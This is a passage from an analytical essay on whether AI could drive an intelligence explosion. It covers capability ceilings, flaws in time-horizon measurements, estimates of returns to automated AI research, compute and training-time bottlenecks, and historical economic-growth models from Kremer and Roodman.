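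These ceilings may also be temporary. Solomonoff noted that computing had kept up its pace only by moving from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. An AI that reached the limit of silicon could look for a replacement. But it would depend on one of the slowest loops, since people or machines would have to build new factories before it could run on the new hardware.

Training data may set a ceiling too. People leave much of what they know unwritten, such as how a carpenter feels that a joint is about to split, or what everybody in an office takes for granted. Ord suggests that even a very intelligent system could therefore be unable to learn some skills. This ceiling could differ between projects, because a company with a million robots at work would have data that a company with only text lacks. More data would raise it, but some data take a fixed time to collect, such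 as the results of a ten-year drug trial.

The last ceiling on the list depends most directly on the starting point, because a flaw in the AI that began the climb may make it stall early. Ord doesn't say which flaw, but it could be poor judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

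Much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A system trained this way might keep getting better at all tasks with checkable answers but still choose poor research directions, and its successors might inherit this weakness. Progress could then stall at a level that a project with better initial judgement could pass. We don't know whether this would happen, because judgement may improve along with other abilities.

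AI research could continue after an explosion stalled. People or a rival's AI could keep looking for a way past the obstacle, and others could copy whatever they found. Wherever the search continued for long enough, capability would approach the limits set by physics. A common final level is therefore fairly plausible in the distant future, but much less so in the years just after an explosion. Reaching it would still require someone willing and able to keep searching, and a government satisfied with the AI it had could forbid work on anything better.

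These differences don't necessarily affect whether superintelligence arrives. If even the lowest ceiling is far above human ability, every explosion produces superintelligence, though some produce more capable systems than others. But if a flaw stops improvement below human ability, superintelligence doesn't arrive until somebody fixes the flaw.

### When the measure creates the explosion

The average time between a system's mistakes can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Ord argues that METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, has a similar problem.

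METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert and fits a curve to each AI's chance of success on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which that chance is one half. The set of tasks used until late 2026 could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used much longer tasks for a November update. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now have time horizons of about a working week, and that the figure doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

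Suppose for simplicity that an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. With a time horizon of 40 hours, it succeeds at 98.3 percent of one-hour tasks. With a horizon of 80 hours, it succeeds at 99.1 percent, and with an infinite horizon at 100 percent. Going from 40 hours to infinity thus adds less than two percentage points on one-hour tasks, but it raises the success rate on 400-hour tasks from 0.1 to 100 percent. An infinite horizon would still mean only that the system never fails at the kinds of task in the test. Ord notes that such a system might be worse than people at learning on the job or at creative work, and that other systems might solve harder problems with much less computing.

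A measure can also hide progress. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that measuring a 99 percent time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If faults in the tasks kept every score at or below 98 percent, the estimated 99 percent horizon would be zero for every model, even one that never made a mistake.

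Equal steps on the time-horizon scale aren't always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

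Ord raises a related problem for models of self-improvement that track an AI's computational efficiency. If a system needs half as much computing to do the same work, these models count that as twice as much AI labour. But even unlimited AI labour might not be enough to master fields where nobody has a clear way to score the answers. Two projects could both complete an explosion in efficiency and still end up with different abilities.

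### What measurements taken along the way can settle

Even if people agreed on a good measure and tracked it carefully, they could not tell from the record alone whether a singularity was coming, because that depends on growth at levels of capability that no system has yet reached.

Suppose two projects start with a capability A of 1 and both follow dA/dt = 0.1A², with t in years. One keeps following this equation and reaches infinity after ten years. The other switches to ordinary exponential growth when its capability reaches 1,000, so it never reaches infinity. Their records are identical until less than four days before the end of year ten.

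Ord gives the example of a system that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Under the usual power-law equation, a rising growth rate leads to a singularity. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as exp(0.05t²), where t is in months. It increases more than a thousandfold in the first year but never reaches a singularity. Slow growth does not rule out a singularity, since growth may speed up at a higher level of capability. Ord treats accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion and diminishing returns as limited evidence against one.

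Real measurements are also noisy. In 2026 Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Near the boundary between explosive and ordinary growth, tiny differences in the feedback lead to completely different outcomes, and errors this large would hide those differences.

This limits what one can infer from the best recent evidence of acceleration, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had also seen no bottleneck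 or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends heavily on the condition that the acceleration compounds. We would expect a doubling of speed early in the acceleration phase, but we can't tell from the doubling alone how short the rounds can get or where the plateau lies.

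An explosion could be dangerous even without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Those figures would show whether the generations are still getting shorter.

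## How strong the feedback is in AI research

Anthropic's doubled pace of progress could be the start of an explosion or a one-off gain. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each improvement takes more effort than the last because researchers find the easy ones first. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones pointed out a problem with the growth theories of the time. They implied that twice as many researchers would make technology improve at twice the percentage rate. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown about fivefold since 1950, yet economic growth had not sped up. Jones proposed an equation that fits both facts:

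dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. It is 1 if ten people achieve ten times as much as one person, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

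If β is above 0, technology keeps growing exponentially only if the research workforce also grows exponentially. In steady growth, technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of the workforce.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this model to AI software, meaning everything that makes AI better on the same chips, such as training methods, data and the tools around a model. They imagine AI that can do all of this research itself, with a fixed amount of hardware. Better software then strengthens the research workforce, because the same chips can run more or smarter AI researchers. They call runaway progress under these conditions a *software intelligence explosion*.

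Their toy example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

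Eth and Davidson summarise the two effects in one number, the returns to research, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. They call it r, but that letter already stands for the exponent in dA/dt = kAʳ, so we call it ρ (rho). In Jones's terms, ρ is λ/β. When ρ is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the one before, and a workforce twice as large does it in the same time. The doublings get faster if ρ is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

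To see how ρ relates to r, suppose that AI makes up the whole workforce. On fixed hardware L is proportional to A, and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent r is therefore 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 when λ is larger than β, which is also when ρ is above 1. The two thresholds are the same, although the numbers otherwise differ. If AI researchers never duplicate each other's work, λ is 1 and r = 2 − 1/ρ:

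| Returns to research, ρ | Exponent, r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.63 |

The exponent of 2 in the earlier example of two projects would require research that never gets harder. In that example, a project that started 10 percent ahead was eleven times as capable as its rival after nine years. With ρ at 1.5 and the same k, it would be only 1.15 times as capable after nine years, and the explosion would come after about 30 years instead of ten. Moderate returns can therefore make an explosion certain while leaving two projects close together for most of the time before it.

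### Estimates from data

Researchers can estimate ρ before AI takes over the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect central estimates from several fields, most of which come from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of ρ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
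| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |

The estimate for image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI, but it is very uncertain, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 that includes the threshold. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting people who had published in the field, which counts a leading researcher and a first-year student equally. The figure for algorithms in general is rougher still. Eth and Davidson divided a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by the 7 percent annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

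According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, frequent measurements of software progress are rare, but they exist for Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Computer chess therefore has unusually good data, and it is also the only field with a central estimate below 1. Eth and Davidson give this estimate less weight because the chess algorithms Epoch AI studied don't rely on the neural networks behind today's AI.

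Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures upward, because most count only efficiency, meaning how much less computing a system needs to do the same task. A language model that learns to debug programs is worth more to a laboratory than one that writes the same text with half the computing. Eth and Davidson think such new abilities could double ρ, and that improvements after a model's initial training could double it again. Their best guess for ρ is therefore about 1 to 4 while hardware keeps growing. With hardware fixed, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, which corresponds to an exponent r between 0 and 1.5.

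They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent if hardware stays fixed once AI can do all the research and people don't prevent the explosion. That estimate falls far short of showing that every path leads to an explosion. But their question is mostly about technology, so the answer would be much the same for any company using similar methods.

The date of automation matters, though, because returns must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware can run. Eth and Davidson argue that the sooner AI takes over the research, the more room for improvement is left and the more likely ρ is to still be above 1. Two histories with the same technology could therefore differ in whether an explosion happens, if people in one of them had already found most of the improvements before AI took over.

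It is hard to say how much room is left to make AI training more efficient. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest AI training runs at the time used almost 10²⁶, and Eth and Davidson expected the first fully automated researchers to need far more. If so, AI could become over a hundred times more efficient at learning before it matched people's efficiency.

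Later work questions whether research effort drives software progress as the model assumes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured progress may come from better data, and that a few innovations that work best at large scale may account for much of the gain in efficiency. If a laboratory gets such a gain by buying more chips, crediting the gain to researchers overstates the returns to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds a substantial probability that returns are above 1, but describes the data as weak and the models as misspecified. It recommends experiments to measure the returns directly.

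### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, and they had more computing power every year in the period that the estimates cover. If that growth made their ideas productive, a million AI systems doing research on a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe this problem with the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose research output depends equally on labour and computing at the start, and computing then stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double output. At 0.8, it could multiply output by 16, and at 1 or more, output could grow without limit.

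*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) quotes Epoch AI's version of the objection, which is that if labour and computing complement each other, acceleration can last only until computing becomes the bottleneck. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two in AI research, but noted that such complementarity is common in other parts of the economy.

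*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives conflicting estimates of how easily labour can substitute for computing in AI research. In its baseline model, labour substitutes easily, which leaves an explosion possible. Its second model assumes that the experiments that matter are those at the frontier, which need more computing as the best AI models grow. Labour then substitutes poorly, and computing remains a bottleneck. The dispute is therefore largely about whether an idea that works in a small AI model will reliably work in a large one.

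Eth and Davidson give some reasons to expect that AI research can often speed up without more computing power. OpenAI predicted certain properties of its model GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. AI researchers with time to spare could check every design for bugs before running it and stop an experiment as soon as the answer was clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as improving the instructions and tools used with a finished model.

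None of this shows that progress would continue at full speed. If small experiments were as good as large ones, laboratories would already save money by running only small ones. But people's time is scarce today and computing power is growing, so laboratories have had less reason to look for research methods that use a lot of thought and few chips.

### The time it takes to train a model

The other brake Eth and Davidson consider is the months it takes to train a new model. If every generation took two months to train, progress could be fast, but there would be no singularity, for the reason given in the previous section.

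They reply that a laboratory can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could finish in a third of the time and still train the model with ten times as much effective computing. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, they would fit into eight months. A model by Davidson suggests that the need for training would make progress from fully automated research to strongly superhuman AI take one to three times as long.

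This arithmetic requires the runs to keep getting shorter forever, which Toby Ord thinks is very unlikely. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a singularity is harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics suggest. The disagreement affects how an explosion ends more than whether one begins. A dozen runs that shrink from two months to three weeks would be a very rapid acceleration, even if later runs could not be shorter.

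Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, therefore ask how far an explosion would go, not only whether ρ is above 1. Their model includes the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, the returns to research, the distance to the limits of software and the losses from having many AIs work in parallel. They guess about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. So even if ρ is above 1, the explosion might end before it produces ten years of progress.

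### How much of the research AI already does

Companies have begun to report how much of their research AI does. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, collects some of the figures. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26 percent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, are among the paper's authors, so the paper is not independent of these companies.

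The 26 percent figure is a more demanding measure than the share of code AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May. A model can write nearly all of a program while a person decides what the program should do, notices when the result looks odd and works out why.

Going from 1 to 26 percent in five months is very fast, but most of the speedup from automation comes when it is almost complete. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the other 74 percent, research would go 1.35 times as fast. With 90 percent automated it would go ten times as fast, and with 99 percent a hundred times. So the share can rise steeply for a while with little effect on the pace. Research would then speed up quickly if the last few percent were no harder to automate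 than the rest.

METR has estimated how much faster Anthropic is now improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

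The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that the speed-up has some cause other than faster growth in training compute. They also think that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025 than now.

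METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If they had, a company with full access to its own data can pass such a threshold without recognising it.

These measurements mostly concern tasks with clear answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on questions without them. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The original researchers, who had spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper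 as conference reviewers would.

The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but both papers clearly failed. One scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other scored 1. The agents proposed research directions much like those of the human researchers. They rejected their own hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings.

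They used time and criticism just as poorly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, but their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both used less than half of their budget, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest.

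Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. To check whether the software around the model caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own coding tool and saw nearly all of them again.

Stronger models have appeared since, and *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a newer test. Its 45 research tasks, written by about 60 AI researchers, range from choosing training data to designing model architectures. The agent starts each task with a working baseline and is graded on how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score it closes. In December 2026 the best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 percent of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4 percent.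 On tasks about pre-training, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its abilities, no model averaged more than 6.2 percent.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Their definition is stricter than AI merely helping to build AI, which has been happening for some time. A perfect score in their results can mean 100 percent accuracy or zero error, which human experts might not reach either, so the scores are not percentages of human skill. The weak results on pre-training still matter, because if AI can't improve that phase, people remain in charge of a slow and important part of the loop.

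### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the growth would last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He rejects the further claim that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond ours. Nick Bostrom's model of an explosion, for example, has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becoming infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

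- *Ideas get harder to find.* In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one.
- *One bottleneck is enough.* If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole is only ten times as fast.
- *Matter and energy are limited.* The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions.
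- *Performance lags behind computing power.* In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear gains.

The first of these is true but doesn't settle the matter, since Eth and Davidson's model includes it. The outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. For his own example of computer chips, Thorstad cites research finding that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. To sustain that pace, the industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold, which is about four doublings, and it got about 21 doublings of the transistor count in return. That is roughly five for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1.

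People did the research that improved chips, and better chips did not add engineers. The workforce therefore grew only as fast as companies could hire, which kept progress from becoming explosive. Full automation of research would remove that limit for software, but chips would still need factories and machines that take years to build.

The point about linear gains depends on the choice of scale, as the chess ratings example showed. Eth and Davidson avoid choosing a scale for intelligence by measuring how useful software is for research. An improvement counts as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies. This definition is sensible, but the data mostly record how much computing power a fixed task needs. Nobody has yet measured over many years how many copies a new ability is worth.

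Thorstad makes a stronger objection in his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers always build proportionally more intelligent machines. Chalmers pointed out that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this example comes from one moment very early in the history of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it provides little evidence about whether returns stay high through many rounds of improvement.

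The same holds for estimates of ρ. Epoch AI's figure for image recognition comes from the decade after 2012, when people did the research and computing power was growing. For an explosion to make software a million times more powerful, ρ would have to stay above 1 for 20 doublings, on fixed hardware, with machines doing the research. Eth and Davidson don't claim to know that it would, which is one reason for their wide range. But Thorstad doesn't show that ρ would fall below 1 early either, and software could improve a great deal before it did.

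Having too many researchers at once also creates friction. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, because repetition and loss increase as laboratories add computing and agents. In Jones's equation, this means a low λ. With ρ at 1.5, lowering λ from 1 to 0.3 reduces the exponent r from 1.33 to 1.1, and the explosion that came after 30 years in the example above would take 100 years. Duplication can therefore greatly delay an explosion even when returns stay above the threshold.

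### Naam's calculation

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, agrees that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates from current data that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

He uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026). Each link in the model's feedback loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the quantity before it rises by 1 percent. The loop's strength is the product of these elasticities. If an improvement in AI raises research output enough to improve AI again by the same percentage, the strength is 1 and the process can keep itself going.

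On this scale, Naam's estimate puts the current strength at about 0.1 to 0.2. A 10 percent improvement would lead to a further 1 or 2 percent, then a tenth or a fifth of that, and so on, for a total of about 11 to 12.5 percent. In a rough calculation, Wu also finds the loops too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but adds that they appear to be getting stronger.

This is compatible with Eth and Davidson's range for ρ of 0.5 to 2, because the numbers apply to different situations. Suppose ρ is 1.5 and people still do the parts of research that limit its speed, so 10 percent better AI software adds only 1 percent to the total research effort. That 1 percent eventually improves the software by 1.5 percent, so the strength of the loop is 0.15, within Naam's range. If AI did all the research, 10 percent better software would add 10 percent to the effort and lead to a further 15 percent improvement.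 The strength would then be 1.5, although ideas had not become any easier to find.

Naam's figure is therefore evidence that today's feedback loop cannot run away, but it is weaker evidence about fully automated research. It would apply there only if the feedback stayed near its present strength as people left the process, perhaps because computing power had become the limit on progress. The estimates of ρ are weaker evidence about today's loop, because they assume that AI can replace every researcher, including those who choose the questions. The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues show that the agents of mid-2026 were far from doing that.

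Naam also argued in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, is now the best reply on this point. It does not refute his calculation, because METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing while the company kept adding chips. A feedback loop with a strength of 0.15 can contribute to faster progress as long as outside inputs such as chips keep growing. To tell whether the loop is self-sustaining or only a strong contributor, one would have to see whether progress kept speeding up after those inputs stopped growing.

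Wu's model also separates narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might improve steadily on the benchmarks that AI researchers use but much less at other work, such as running a business. A laboratory could then record an explosion by its own measures while the rest of the economy progressed at an ordinary pace. METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't rule this out.

AI could still become superintelligent if the sceptics are right about the feedback loop. In Eth and Davidson's example of a fizzle, ρ is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months on fixed hardware, then slows further. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, wrote in his introduction that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an explosion. In *Does it really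 matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on an explosion at all.

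## What the long record of economic growth shows

Nobody has observed a complete intelligence explosion, but the human economy has had a similar feedback loop for thousands of years. People invent better tools and crops, which feed more people, who then invent more. Plagues and wars have interrupted this loop, and some societies went through it in isolation. Economic history is therefore a partial test of whether a self-reinforcing process heads toward the same point whatever happens along the way.

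### A date for infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population, which is the power law from the earlier sections with an exponent r close to 2. Their best-fitting curve gives the population in any year as about 180 billion divided by the number of years left until 13 November 2026, when the population would become infinite.

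The doomsday date was evidently a joke, but world population kept up with the curve for decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that population was ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, the two diverged around 2000. For 2016, ten years before the date, the curve gives 18 billion people, more than twice as many as were alive.

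The essay *1960*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, claims that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods would have projected infinite growth for the early 21st century, and that the projected date never moved by more than a century or two.

The population estimates in Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, don't bear this out. With r equal to 2, two population figures are enough to fix the date. If population rises from p₁ to p₂ in n years, it becomes infinite n·p₁/(p₂ − p₁) years after the second figure:

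| Period | Population, millions | Implied date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 to 170 | about 420 |
| 1 to 200 | 170 to 190 | about 1890 |
| 200 to 400 | 190 to 190 | never |
| 400 to 600 | 190 to 200 | about 4400 |
| 800 to 1000 | 220 to 265 | about 1980 |
| 1200 to 1400 | 360 to 350 | never |
| 1500 to 1600 | 425 to 545 | about 1950 |
| 1600 to 1700 | 545 to 610 | about 2540 |
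| 1700 to 1800 | 610 to 900 | about 2010 |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 to 1,625 | about 2020 |

The later dates agree better partly because less time was left, so the same percentage error shifted the date by fewer years. Estimates based on economic output instead of population vary less, but they still depend on the period used. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth between AD 0 and 500 implies a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies the late 20th century. Growth therefore sped up over the long run, but not toward one fixed date.

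### Why larger populations grew faster

Kremer, an economist, explained the acceleration with two assumptions. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people improve technology at twice the percentage rate. Technology also limits population, because people have more children whenever food allows until income falls back to subsistence. Putting the two together gives

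growth rate of population = [g/(1 − α)] · p

Here p is population, g is research productivity per person and 1 − α is the share of output that goes to land. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until AD 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2 percent a year.

Shocks interrupted this rise. The Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300, and the Black Death then killed about a third of Europe's people. By 1500 world population was nonetheless well above its level in 1200 and growing faster than before the Mongol conquests. In Kremer's model, population recovers because a plague kills people but leaves most of their knowledge behind, so the land can soon support as many people as before.

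World population began to grow again, but the recovery did not make up for two centuries without growth or restore the earlier balance between regions. By Kremer's figures, China's share of the world's people fell from 32 percent in 1200 to 26 percent in 1500, while Europe's rose from 16 to 19 percent.

### Societies cut off by the sea

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, near Tasmania. If larger populations invent faster, the larger regions should then have developed more advanced technology, and Kremer found that they had. When Columbus sailed, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, then Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. The chance of the first four regions falling into this order at random is 1 in 24,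 or 1 in 120 for all five.

Kremer also fitted his equation to the Old World and used it to predict how densely people would live elsewhere:

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | used for the fit |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model predicts the near-standstill in Australia and Tasmania, but it predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual population density. Five regions are also a small sample, and large regions have other advantages, such as more wild species that people can farm. Still, these regions are the closest thing in human history to repeated runs of the same process.

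Societies that were isolated from one another developed differently. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and archaeologists have found that they once made bone tools but lost the skill. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer notes that if societies can lose technology, his model has several steady states and some paths that end in extinction. He thinks this matters little for the world as a whole.

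### A model that explodes or collapses

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave chance a larger role. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roughly, his equation is

growth rate = sYᴮ + δ + random shock

Y is gross world product, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, δ covers wear and decay, and B is the strength of the feedback. Shocks occur at every moment and affect later growth. Fitting the model to data from 10,000 BC to 2019 gives a B of about 0.55, which corresponds to an exponent r of 1.55. This is lower than Kremer's exponent but still above the threshold of 1.

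The model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) makes an eventual explosion in economic growth all but certain from the world of 2019, with a median date of 2047. Nearly every path in the model eventually explodes, but chance can shift the date by 8,000 years. Of twenty simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BC, one explodes by 3000 BC and others have not done so by AD 5000.

Whether growth explodes at all depends on where the simulation begins. When Roodman started from estimates for one million BC, growth never exploded in 97.8 percent of the simulated histories. He suggests that either the model is missing something important, such as the change that came with language, or it is roughly right and humanity was very lucky. We would see a successful history in either case, because nobody is left in the failed ones to study them.

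Roodman also built a model without shocks, in which output adds to technology, population, capital and skills. Suppose an economy has one unit of each and produces one unit a year. If all four double, output quadruples, because twice the people, capital and skills produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again. If each input then grows by four units, to six, output reaches 36. Standard economic models don't produce this acceleration because their technology and population grow at fixed rates.

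When the inputs also wear out, a tiny difference in their starting values can change the long-run outcome. Roodman ran the model twice with the same initial population, but started the other three inputs at 0.03117 in the first run and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy exploded around 1800, and the second sank into a poverty trap. He then added natural resources that production uses up. The explosion came about a thousand years sooner and exhausted the resources, and output fell to zero.

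Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and he hopes the collapse in his models is unrealistic, since people change their behaviour when resources run short. He concludes that growth that feeds on itself is unstable and could turn sharply up or down. This weakens the idea that history leads to the same end from any starting point, since his models have at least two possible outcomes.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps

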